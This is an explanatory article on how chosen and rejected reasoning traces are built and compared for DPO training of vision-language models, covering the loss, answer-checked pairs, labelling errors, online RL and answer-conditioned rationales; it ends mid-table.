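# Preference pairs of reasoning traces for vision-language models: how the rejected traces are made and compared

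## What a preference pair of reasoning traces is, and how DPO learns from it

A preference pair of reasoning traces consists of two written chains of reasoning about the same image and question, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Researchers use these pairs to train vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. A common way to train on the pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss function from 2023.

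A vision-language model usually joins two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, and a language model takes in those vectors and the question and writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *From Perception to Cognition*, a survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), separates failures of perception, in which the model gets a visual detail wrong, from failures of cognition, in which the chain of inference breaks. According to the survey, most of these models encode the image once at the start and never go back to it, so a long reply can stop matching what the image shows. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a statement about the image that the image does not support.

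The trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that the model writes before or together with its final answer. Take an invented bar chart with three bars: beef at 10, lamb at 7 and pork at 4. The question is how much larger beef is than lamb, and the right answer is 3. A model might write any of these responses:

| Name | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 7. 10 − 7 = 3. | 3 |
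| Misread | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 6. 10 − 6 = 4. | 4 |
| Lucky | The beef bar reaches 9. The lamb bar reaches 6. 9 − 6 = 3. | 3 |

The misread response has one perception error, which makes its answer wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The lucky response has two perception errors that happen to cancel, so anyone who checked only the final answer would mark it correct.

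### Learning from good examples only

The simplest way to teach a model to write traces is supervised fine-tuning: collect good responses, then adjust the model's weights so that those responses become more probable. Write $v$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid v, q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the whole response. The loss is then the average negative log-probability of the $N$ examples:

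$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^{(i)} \mid v^{(i)}, q^{(i)}\right)$$

The model generates a response one token at a time, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the image, the question and the tokens before it.

Training examples have to contain traces to teach reasoning. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model on 26,000 short answers to questions about charts. Its accuracy rose by 2.9 points when it answered directly, but by only 0.6 when it wrote a trace. When they trained instead on GPT-4o's traces for 193,000 questions of many kinds, average accuracy with a trace rose from 62.7% to 73.2% over eight benchmarks.

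Fine-tuning on good examples alone can improve a model a lot. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own responses and receives a reward for right answers. On Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 39.1% to 47.7%, while GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it to 45.7%. On the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO scored slightly higher than fine-tuning (54.2% against 53.6%). Neither comparison included DPO, but they are a reason to doubt any blanket claim that imitating good examples fails.

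Imitation does not show the model which tokens are errors. Fine-tuning on the sound response makes "7" more probable after "The lamb bar reaches", which lowers the probability of "6" along with that of every other token at that position. The misread response as a whole can also become more probable, because it shares most of its wording with the sound one.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed this in a small model. They fine-tuned OPT-350M only on the chosen responses of a dialogue dataset and also tracked the log-probabilities of the rejected ones. Both rose together, and some rejected responses became more probable than the chosen ones. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern with reasoning traces. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the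 incorrect solutions also became more probable and remained only slightly less probable than the correct ones. Both results come from text without images, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of input.

### The DPO loss

DPO puts the rejected response into the loss. For one pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid v,q)}\right]\right)$$

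and training averages this over all pairs. The symbols are as follows.

- $v$ and $q$ are the image and the question, the same for both responses.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "loser").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which DPO starts. According to *VaPR* (2025), which builds preference pairs for vision-language models, this is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning.
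- Each logarithm of a fraction is a log-ratio, and it measures how far training has moved a response from where it began. A log-ratio of +2 means that the response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model; −3 means about one twentieth as probable.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that scales the difference between the two log-ratios. The scaled difference is the margin.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

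The formula comes out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate model to predict a reward $r$ from people's comparisons, and then tune the language model to earn a high reward while a penalty, with weight $\beta$, holds it near the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both stages with the single loss above, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, works through the derivation line by line. Its core is short. With $x = (v,q)$, the model that best solves the penalized problem is

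$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this for the reward makes $r(x,y)$ equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $y$ between $\pi^*$ and the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that is the same for every response to $x$.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The subtraction removes $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is impractical to compute because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and leaves the expression inside the DPO loss. The term cancels only because both responses answer the same image and question.

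### The loss in numbers

Let $m$ stand for the margin. The gradient of the loss, which tells the optimizer how to change the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v,q) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v,q)\right]$$

The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight that sets how hard a given pair pushes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Zhang and colleagues and later work on visual reasoning use, some cases look like this:

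| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both down | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Moved the wrong way | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

In the second row, the difference between the log-ratios is 2 − (−3) = 5, the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47 and the weight is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. The pair still changes the model, but less than it did at the start. If the log-ratios reached +20 and −30, the margin would be 5 and the weight under 0.01, so the pair would have almost no further effect. With a larger $\beta$, the weight falls faster as the log-ratios move apart. At $\beta = 0.5$, log-ratios of +2 and −3 already give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of about 0.08.

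Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5, because the loss measures change from the reference model and there is none at the start. This is true even if the model already assigns the chosen response a thousand times the probability of the rejected one.

The third row shows a known weakness. Both responses have become less probable, yet the loss is as low as in the second row. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces this to the shape of the logarithm. Suppose both responses have a probability of 0.10 (real traces are far less probable, but the shape is the same). Lowering the rejected one by 0.09 moves its logarithm by 2.3, while raising the chosen one by 0.09 moves its logarithm by only 0.64, so the same change in probability widens the margin more when it is made to the rejected response. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss can keep falling even if the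 chosen response also becomes less probable, and the lost probability may go to text that appears in neither response.

Pang and colleagues saw this on the mathematics problems. The untrained model solved 55.6% of them. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone raised accuracy to 65.2%, but plain DPO on the pairs reached only 61.8%, and the chosen solutions became less probable during the run. When the researchers added a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen solution to the DPO loss, the chosen solutions became more probable again and accuracy reached 73.1%. The rejected solutions evidently held useful information that was missing from fine-tuning on the chosen ones, and that plain DPO failed to extract. These results come from one text model on one benchmark, so the differences may not be the same size with images.

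### A response as a trace plus an answer

A response $y$ has two parts, the trace $c$ and the final answer $a$. In the training format of Zhang and colleagues, a fixed marker line separates them so that a program can extract the answer. Because the model writes the trace first, the probability of the response factorizes, as Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, set out:

$$\pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

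The first factor is the probability of the trace given the image and question, and the second is the probability of the answer given the image, question and trace. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each log-ratio in the DPO loss is a log-ratio for the trace plus a log-ratio for the answer.

The two members of a pair can therefore differ in the trace, the answer, or both. The sound and misread examples differ in both, while the sound and lucky examples differ only in the trace, since both end in 3. A pair that differs only in the answer can be made by attaching the answer 4 to a copy of the sound trace. The trace terms are then identical on both sides and cancel, so the model can learn only that 3 rather than 4 follows the trace containing "10 − 7 =".

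Tokens that two traces share at the start also cancel. The sound and misread responses both begin "The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches", and those tokens contribute equally to both log-ratios. The responses first differ at the next number, 7 in one and 6 in the other, which is where the error is. After that, even matching words don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs.

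Traces are much longer than answers. Zhang and colleagues' traces cluster around 100 tokens, while direct answers have fewer than five. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) notes that a fine-tuning loss that weights every token equally therefore comes mostly from the reasoning. DPO's log-ratios are also sums over tokens, and most of the terms come from the trace. This doesn't establish that the model learns most from the trace, however. Kong and colleagues doubt that the standard loss trains the trace enough, so they add a separate loss term for the link between trace and answer.

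There is some evidence that DPO training can locate a faulty word without labels marking its position. For each token in a few responses, Zhang and colleagues computed the log-ratio of its probability under their DPO-trained model to its probability under the starting model. One response, about a chart of foods, listed "Lamb" as "Beef", and the log-ratio dropped sharply at the mistake. They present these responses as illustrations and don't report how often the drop coincides with an error.

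### Three choices in every method

Anyone who builds preference pairs has to decide where the chosen and rejected traces each come from and what the loss compares.

A chosen trace can come from a person, a larger model or the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from their own fine-tuned model and took the chosen traces from those that reached the right answer. Kong and colleagues ran a tree search over possible reasoning steps and kept the path that a separate verifier model scored highest.

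Zhang and colleagues used sampled traces with wrong answers as the rejected traces. Kong and colleagues instead took a sampled trace and deleted the 20% of its tokens that depended most on the image. Lambert describes a cruder method used for two text-only models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. Their developers took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Researchers disagree about whether the responses should be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained.

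The loss, finally, can compare whole responses, as in the formula above, or it can compare parts of them.

These choices matter because the chart's true values affect the loss only through the labels. A program that pairs responses by checking the final answer could usefully pair sound, as the chosen response, with misread, as the rejected one. It could never pair sound with lucky, since both answers are right. But it could pair lucky, as the chosen response, with misread, as the rejected one. Those two first differ at the height of the beef bar, where the chosen trace has 9 and the rejected trace has 10, so DPO would train the model towards the wrong reading.

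## Pairs sorted by whether the final answer is right

Many datasets of questions about images include a short annotated answer to each question but no reasoning. A program can compare a trace's final answer with that annotation using almost no compute, so this is an easy way to decide which of two traces to prefer. In the resulting outcome-based pairs, the chosen trace ends in the right answer and the rejected trace ends in a wrong one. Building these pairs takes four steps.

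1. Sample many responses to the same image and question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each response, for instance by searching for a fixed marker line.
3. Compare each answer with the annotation and label the response right or wrong.
4. Pair right responses with wrong ones.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues paired right and wrong responses from LLaVA-Reasoner, a LLaVA-NeXT model they had fine-tuned on GPT-4o's traces and on short answers. The model answered each question 32 times. They kept the questions it got right 25% to 85% of the time, so each had at least 8 right and 5 wrong responses, and drew up to three random pairs per question. This produced 64,800 pairs: 24,500 from ChartQA (questions about charts), 18,300 from A-OKVQA (multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge) and 22,000 from mathematics datasets.

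They then ran DPO for one pass over the pairs, using only the first 90 tokens of each response. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on RLAIF-V, a set of 80,000 preference pairs meant to reduce hallucination. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy with a trace | Accuracy answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.4 | 72.8 |
| + DPO on RLAIF-V | 74.6 | 73.0 |
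| + DPO on outcome-based pairs | 75.3 | 73.0 |

The text of the published version (ACL 2025) still gives the gain with a trace as 1.1 points, but the averages in its table differ by 0.9. The largest gains were 1.5 points on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, and 1.2 on ChartQA. Accuracy also rose by about a point on datasets of questions about infographics, documents and science diagrams, although none of the pairs came from them.

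The outcome-based pairs helped only a little, and their advantage over the hallucination pairs isn't stable. On three further benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 52.0 to 53.5 with the outcome-based pairs and to 53.2 with RLAIF-V. That 0.3 difference is too small to be strong evidence that the outcome-based pairs are better.

### Whether the wrong traces add anything

Rejection sampling fine-tuning also samples and checks responses, but it trains the model on the right ones and discards the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues compared it with DPO and found that the better method depended on how well the model could already reason.

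Their weaker model was trained on only 450 traces, plus a large number of short answers. It scored 71.8% on ChartQA when it wrote a trace. DPO on pairs sampled from this model raised the score by 0.5 points to 72.3%, while fine-tuning on its right responses raised it by 6.1 points to 77.9%. The gap is wide, but the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuning set held 260,000 responses from all the datasets and the DPO experiment covered only charts. A model that rarely writes usable traces probably gains most from training on more of its successful ones.

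For the stronger LLaVA-Reasoner, the result went the other way:

| Accuracy with a trace | A-OKVQA | ChartQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.2 | 83.0 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuning on right responses | 85.4 | 84.4 | 49.0 |
| DPO on right–wrong pairs | 87.0 | 84.2 | 52.1 |

Fine-tuning on the correct responses improved performance on the chart benchmark but reduced it on the other two, while DPO improved performance on all three. A plausible reason is that the strong model already produces responses like the correct ones, so it has little to learn from imitating them, whereas the incorrect ones still show where it fails.

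### Using the trained model to score responses

After DPO, a response's log-ratio can also serve as a score. If what the model learned from right and wrong answers generalizes, right responses should score higher than wrong ones, including on questions outside the training set.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 64 responses per question (128 on MathVista) and choosing an answer in different ways. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer and ignores the scores. Weighted voting lets each response vote with a weight that depends on its score. Best-of-N takes the single response with the highest score. The results with 64 responses were:

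| Benchmark | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 87.5 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| ChartQA | 84.9 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| MathVista | 51.9 | 53.0 | 45.5 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 45.6 | 46.4 | 43.6 |

The scores carry some information, since weighting the votes by them improved every result by 0.3 to 1.1 points. But picking the top-scoring response was worse than a plain majority vote on all four benchmarks, and on MathVista it was also worse than the 50.6% that the starting model reaches with one ordinary response. The paper's description of the DPO model as a strong verifier therefore seems too generous.

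The outcome-based pairs trained a better scorer than the hallucination pairs from RLAIF-V. With the RLAIF-V pairs, best-of-64 reached only 80.1% on ChartQA and 40.8% on MMMU. But all these figures count right answers, so they can't show whether the scorer favors sound reasoning or just reasoning that tends to reach the right answer.

The scores of single words are more direct evidence about the reasoning. Besides the chart response that confused lamb with beef, the paper shows responses about a diagram of the moon's phases. The score dropped where a response placed the lit side of the moon on the left instead of the right, and again where it named the phase "Gibbous" instead of "Crescent". Labels for whole responses can produce these drops over many pairs, because false statements are more common in traces that end in a wrong answer.

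### The same procedure with millions of pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the procedure on a much larger scale. They sampled responses from the open model InternVL2-8B, prompting it to reason before stating a final answer in a fixed format. Their dataset, MMPR, contains about 2.5 million samples made by answer checking. It has another 750,000 for questions without a checkable answer, and for these the model completed the rejected responses without the image.

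A response that never reached a clear final answer also counted as wrong. A model can tell such a response from a finished one without judging the reasoning, so these pairs mostly train it to finish in the requested format. The model appears to have learned this, as its score on IFEval, a text-only test of instruction following, rose from 52.3 to 56.4, compared with 53.6 after fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to counting responses without a clear final answer as wrong.

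They trained the model with Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which adds two terms to the DPO loss. The headline result is a rise on MathVista from 58.3% to 67.0%, about level with the 67.2% of InternVL2-76B, a model nearly ten times as large. But the 58.3% comes from the original model answering directly. When it wrote a trace, it reached only 56.8%. Comparing traces with traces gives a larger gain and also separates out the effect of the chosen responses:

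| InternVL2-8B, answering with a trace | M3CoT | MathVista | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 67.8 | 64.2 | 84.0 |
| Trained on the pairs with MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 88.1 |

M3CoT tests multi-step reasoning in several subjects, and POPE asks yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains.

On MathVista, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone accounts for 7.4 of the 10.2 points, so most of that gain doesn't need rejected traces. On M3CoT, the pairs add another 11.4 points, though M3CoT's questions are among the sources of MMPR. Both trained models had that advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but it is weaker evidence of how far the benefit of the rejected traces extends to unfamiliar kinds of questions.

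The table shows that training with MPO on the full pairs beats fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone, but not how much of the difference comes from answer checking. Besides adding the rejected traces, MPO uses a different loss from fine-tuning, and the training set mixes answer-checked pairs with image-blind ones.

The developers kept MPO for the next generation of the model. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that MPO raised the average score over seven reasoning benchmarks at all seven model sizes. The gains ranged from 0.5 points for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 4.5 points for the 38-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points.

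### Right answers from bad reasoning

Answer checking also accepts traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, like the lucky response about the bar chart. On multiple-choice questions, the model can often guess the right answer.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces for a question with four options. Forty are sound and end in the right answer. The other 60 go wrong somewhere and end in an effectively random guess, so 15 of them are right by chance. The program marks all 55 traces with right answers as suitable to be chosen, although 15 of them, or 27%, are unsound.

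The proportion depends heavily on how well the model reasons. Under the same assumptions:

| Sound traces | Right answers | Unsound share of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 55% | 27% |
| 60% | 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 85% | 6% |

These numbers are calculated from the assumptions, not measured. Their range happens to match the limits that Zhang and colleagues set. A four-option question could meet the lower limit of 25% even if every right answer were a guess. Guessing is less likely to produce right answers when a question has no options. If a random guess were right once in 50 tries, the 60 unsound traces would yield about one right answer, and about 3% of the possible chosen traces would be unsound.

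Training can still work with such pairs. In the example with 40 sound traces, every rejected trace is unsound and 73% of the chosen ones are sound, so a random pair usually contrasts sound reasoning with unsound. In the remaining pairs, both traces are unsound, and which one is chosen depends on luck. Over many questions, these pairs change the model's reasoning in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out.

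That argument fails if bad reasoning systematically leads to the right answer. A model might answer that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are, without looking at the one in the image. This habit gives the right answer to most questions about bananas, so traces that follow it are repeatedly labeled as chosen. DPO then strengthens the habit, and collecting more pairs doesn't help. For a vision-language model this is the more serious problem, because training rewards it for ignoring the image.

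### Right answers marked wrong

The opposite error happens when a program marks a right answer wrong, for example because the annotation is "56" and the response ends in "56 meters". Zhang and colleagues found this when testing GPT-4o on 200 questions from ChartQA. Prompted with only the question, it scored 2.7%, largely because it replied in full sentences. Asking for just a value raised the score to 56.4%. An instruction to leave out units raised it to 75.2%, and one to leave out percent signs raised it to 80.3%. Only the prompt changed, so most of the original "errors" were differences in format.

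When a checking rule marks a correct answer wrong, a good trace ends up on the rejected side of a preference pair. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left general questions about photographs and questions about documents out of the answer-checked part of MMPR and used them only for the image-blind pairs. The annotations in VQAv2, for example, are single words or short phrases, so a checking rule would reject a synonym or a complete sentence.

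Sorting pairs by whether the final answer is right limits which questions the method can cover. A simple rule can check answers to mathematics problems, multiple-choice science questions and questions about charts, but usually not answers to open questions about what is happening in a photograph. Those open questions are where a model most needs to describe the image accurately.

Annotations can also be wrong. While preparing their fine-tuning data, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question and its annotated answer, asked it to write its own solution, and discarded cases where its answer differed from the annotation. They inspected some of these cases and found that the annotation was wrong. One image showed a dentist's sign, but the annotation gave "heart" as the body part she works on. Another question asked for the combined earnings of two films. The chart showed that one earned $157.9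 million and the other $146.06 million, which add up to $303.96 million, but the annotation was 204.41, the earnings of a third film.

Such an error reverses the labels for a whole question. Every trace with the correct reading of the sign is rejected, and any trace that ends in "heart" can be chosen.

### Why very easy and very hard questions drop out

A question that the model always gets right yields no rejected trace, and one that it always gets wrong yields no chosen trace. This is a reason to exclude questions at 0% and 100%, but not to set the limits as far in as 25% and 85%. Zhang and colleagues took the practice from the developers of Llama 3 and don't argue for particular values. One reason for the narrower limits is that each of the two kinds of labeling error is concentrated at one end of the range.

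Right answers to very hard questions are rare, so a larger share of those answers is likely to be luck. A question with a wrong annotation also looks very hard, because a competent model's answers keep failing to match the annotation. Dropping questions with low accuracy removes many lucky answers and wrong annotations.

When a question is very easy, a response marked wrong may well be right. Suppose the program misses one right answer in ten because of its format. If a model answers correctly in 95 of 100 responses, the program accepts 85.5 of them on average and rejects 14.5. Of those rejected, 9.5, or about two thirds, have the right answer, and DPO would teach the model to avoid them. At a measured accuracy of 85.5%, the question falls just above the upper limit.

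The same flaw does less damage for a question in the middle of the range. If the model is right 55 times out of 100, the program wrongly rejects 5.5 of those responses along with the 45 wrong ones, so only 11% of the rejected traces have a right answer.

The limits exclude the hardest questions that the model can sometimes solve. A rare success on such a question might be the most informative trace in the dataset, but answer checking can't distinguish it from a lucky guess.

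### Fresh samples instead of stored pairs

The same check of the final answer can drive online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new responses while it trains. In GRPO, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues compared with fine-tuning, the model writes a group of responses to one question. Each gets a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

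$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The model then samples again.

If 2 of 8 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Questions that are much too easy or too hard are therefore useless here, as they are for building pairs.

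Errors in answer checking also affect GRPO. A response that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same advantage as a soundly reasoned one from the same group, and a response that gives the right answer in the wrong format is penalized.

The main difference is when the responses are sampled. Pairs for DPO normally come from the model before training or from another model. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) points out that this feedback can't adapt as the model changes, and that the responses may be unlike anything the model would write. DPO can also use newer samples. The method in that paper samples new reasoning paths throughout training and builds new preferences from them, though the model scores the paths itself instead of checking them against an annotation.

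According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so developers can use responses from any model, including old ones. But the paper also points out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower loss will increase the expected reward.

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on stored pairs with online training, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The stored-pair training used MPO and about 200,000 pairs from a later version of MMPR. The online training used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way but limits the size of each update over whole responses instead of single tokens. This stage used about 70,000 questions, some from recent datasets and the rest from MMPR, where the developers kept only questions with an accuracy between 20% and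 80%.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average over seven reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one round | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two rounds | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then one round of GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO gained 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 for one round of GSPO, but took about a twentieth of the computing time, partly because it reuses existing responses while GSPO has to generate new ones. Running MPO and then GSPO worked better than either alone. It also worked better than two rounds of GSPO, which took nearly twice as much computing time. According to the paper, this is because a model already improved by MPO generates better responses to learn from during GSPO and trains more stably.

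The experiment compares two complete training methods that a developer might choose between, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the samples' age. The methods used different losses and partly different questions, and MPO includes a fine-tuning term for the chosen responses. There is still a good case for combining them. Wang and colleagues found the same order of results in all eight sizes of InternVL3.5 for which they report each stage, from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points to the fine-tuned model, and GSPO added another 2.9 to 9.6.

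The *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models for mobile devices, describes using MPO on the MMPR data for the instruction-following models and GRPO for the "thinking" models. *Video-LMM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, lists Fact-R1 and VerIPO among models that reason about video. Fact-R1's developers used fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, while VerIPO's developers alternated GRPO with DPO and put a verifier between them.

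## Rationales written to fit a given answer

Answer checking produces pairs only from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Developers can avoid that limit by telling a model which answer to reach and asking for reasoning that leads there, called an answer-conditioned rationale. A rationale for the right answer can be the chosen side of a pair, and a rationale for a wrong answer can be the rejected side. This method can also take fewer samples. A model that answers a question correctly once in 50 tries needs 50 samples on average to produce one right response, but a model given the answer may need only one.

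Take the bar chart again, with beef at 10 and lamb at 7. The right answer to the question of how much larger beef is than lamb is 3. Suppose a developer supplies the answer 4 and asks for a rationale. The model might write any of these:

| Route to the supplied answer | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Misreads a bar | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 6. 10 − 6 = 4. |
| Miscalculates | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 7. 10 − 7 = 4. |
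| Asserts the answer | The beef bar is clearly taller than the lamb bar. The difference is 4. |
| Reveals the answer was supplied | Since the answer is 4, the lamb bar must reach 6. |
| Resists | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 7. The difference is 3, not 4. |

When paired with the sound trace, each of the first two rationales lets DPO train the model against a specific error. The third contains hardly any reasoning to compare. With the fourth, DPO can lower the loss by making "Since the answer is 4" less probable, but the model would rarely write that phrase unless it had been given an answer. The fifth is correct, so using it as the rejected trace would train the model against good reasoning.

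### Supplying only the right answer

The best-known early version of the method has no rejected traces and no images. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on its own rationales. They supplied the right answer only for questions that the model had failed:

1. The model answers each training question with a rationale, and a program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
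2. For each failed question, the researchers mark the right answer in the prompt and the model tries again. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in that answer.
3. The researchers remove the mark from the prompt, so the training example looks as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on both sets of rationales and repeat the process with the improved model.

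Supplying answers raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

The number of questions recovered by supplying the answer differed just as much. On CommonsenseQA, about 22% of the questions had no unaided rationale in the final model's training set, and supplying the answer produced a rationale for about 40% of those. On GSM8K, about 72% of the problems had no unaided rationale, and supplying the answer produced one for less than 1% of them. A loose argument can lead to any of CommonsenseQA's five options, while a GSM8K calculation has to produce the right number, so the method may work most often where bad rationales are hardest to detect.

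As an alternative, Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness to get right answers to more questions. The resulting models were worse than those trained without any extra rationales. More of the sampled responses reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning, and training on them hurt generalization.

In a newer text-only method, the model is given the right answer only while it replaces one step of a failed trace. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, pick a step where the model was uncertain, preferring early steps, and instruct the model not to reveal the answer in the replacement. The model then finishes the solution without access to the answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this recovered 170 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed at first. The same procedure without the answer recovered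 155, so most of the recoveries didn't depend on it.

For LLaVA-Reasoner, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the annotated answer to every question, labeled as a reference. They instructed it to describe the visual clues before giving any answer, and not to remark that the reference was correct. They kept only the traces whose final answer matched the annotation.

The reference answer probably made it possible to keep many questions that GPT-4o would otherwise have answered wrongly. When GPT-4o wrote traces without one, it answered 84.7% of ChartQA questions and 63.4% of MathVista questions correctly. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's traces produced a large gain, but it is unclear how much the reference answers contributed, because the comparison model had trained on hardly any traces.

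*KEPO* (2026), a method for training models on questions about medical images, also supplies the right answer. A teacher model first turns that answer into a hint. The model in training then sees both the hint and the answer when it reasons, but is told not to mention either.

### Justifying a wrong score

In *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation*, Tanji and Yamasaki (2025) supplied wrong answers as well as right ones. Their models rate the aesthetic quality of photographs from 0 to 9 and explain the rating. The true scores are average human ratings from two datasets, AVA and AADB, which contain no explanations.

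The prompt asks for a score followed by an explanation, so the researchers could insert a score at the start of the model's response and have the model continue as if it had generated that score. They inserted the true score for the chosen response and, for the rejected response, a wrong score drawn at random from values not close to the true one.

They then made a second dataset by replacing the wrong score in each rejected response with the true score. An invented example for a photograph with a true score of 7 shows the difference:

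| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Score pairs | 7. The tracks lead the eye to the horizon, and the light is warm. | 2. The subject is dull, and the light is flat. |
| Replaced-score pairs | 7. The tracks lead the eye to the horizon, and the light is warm. | 7. The subject is dull, and the light is flat. |

In the second dataset, both responses begin with a score of 7, so the score's contribution to the DPO loss cancels, and the loss depends only on the two explanations that follow the score.

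The first round of training used only the score pairs, because the original models were poor at scoring. From the second round on, Tanji and Yamasaki trained one copy of the model on each dataset, merged the weights of the two copies, and used the merged model to write the pairs for the next round. They measured scoring by the rank correlation between predicted and true scores, where 1 means the same order. GPT-4o rated how well each explanation fitted the predicted score, from 0 to 4. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model from 2024, the results on AVA were:

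| Model | Rank correlation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
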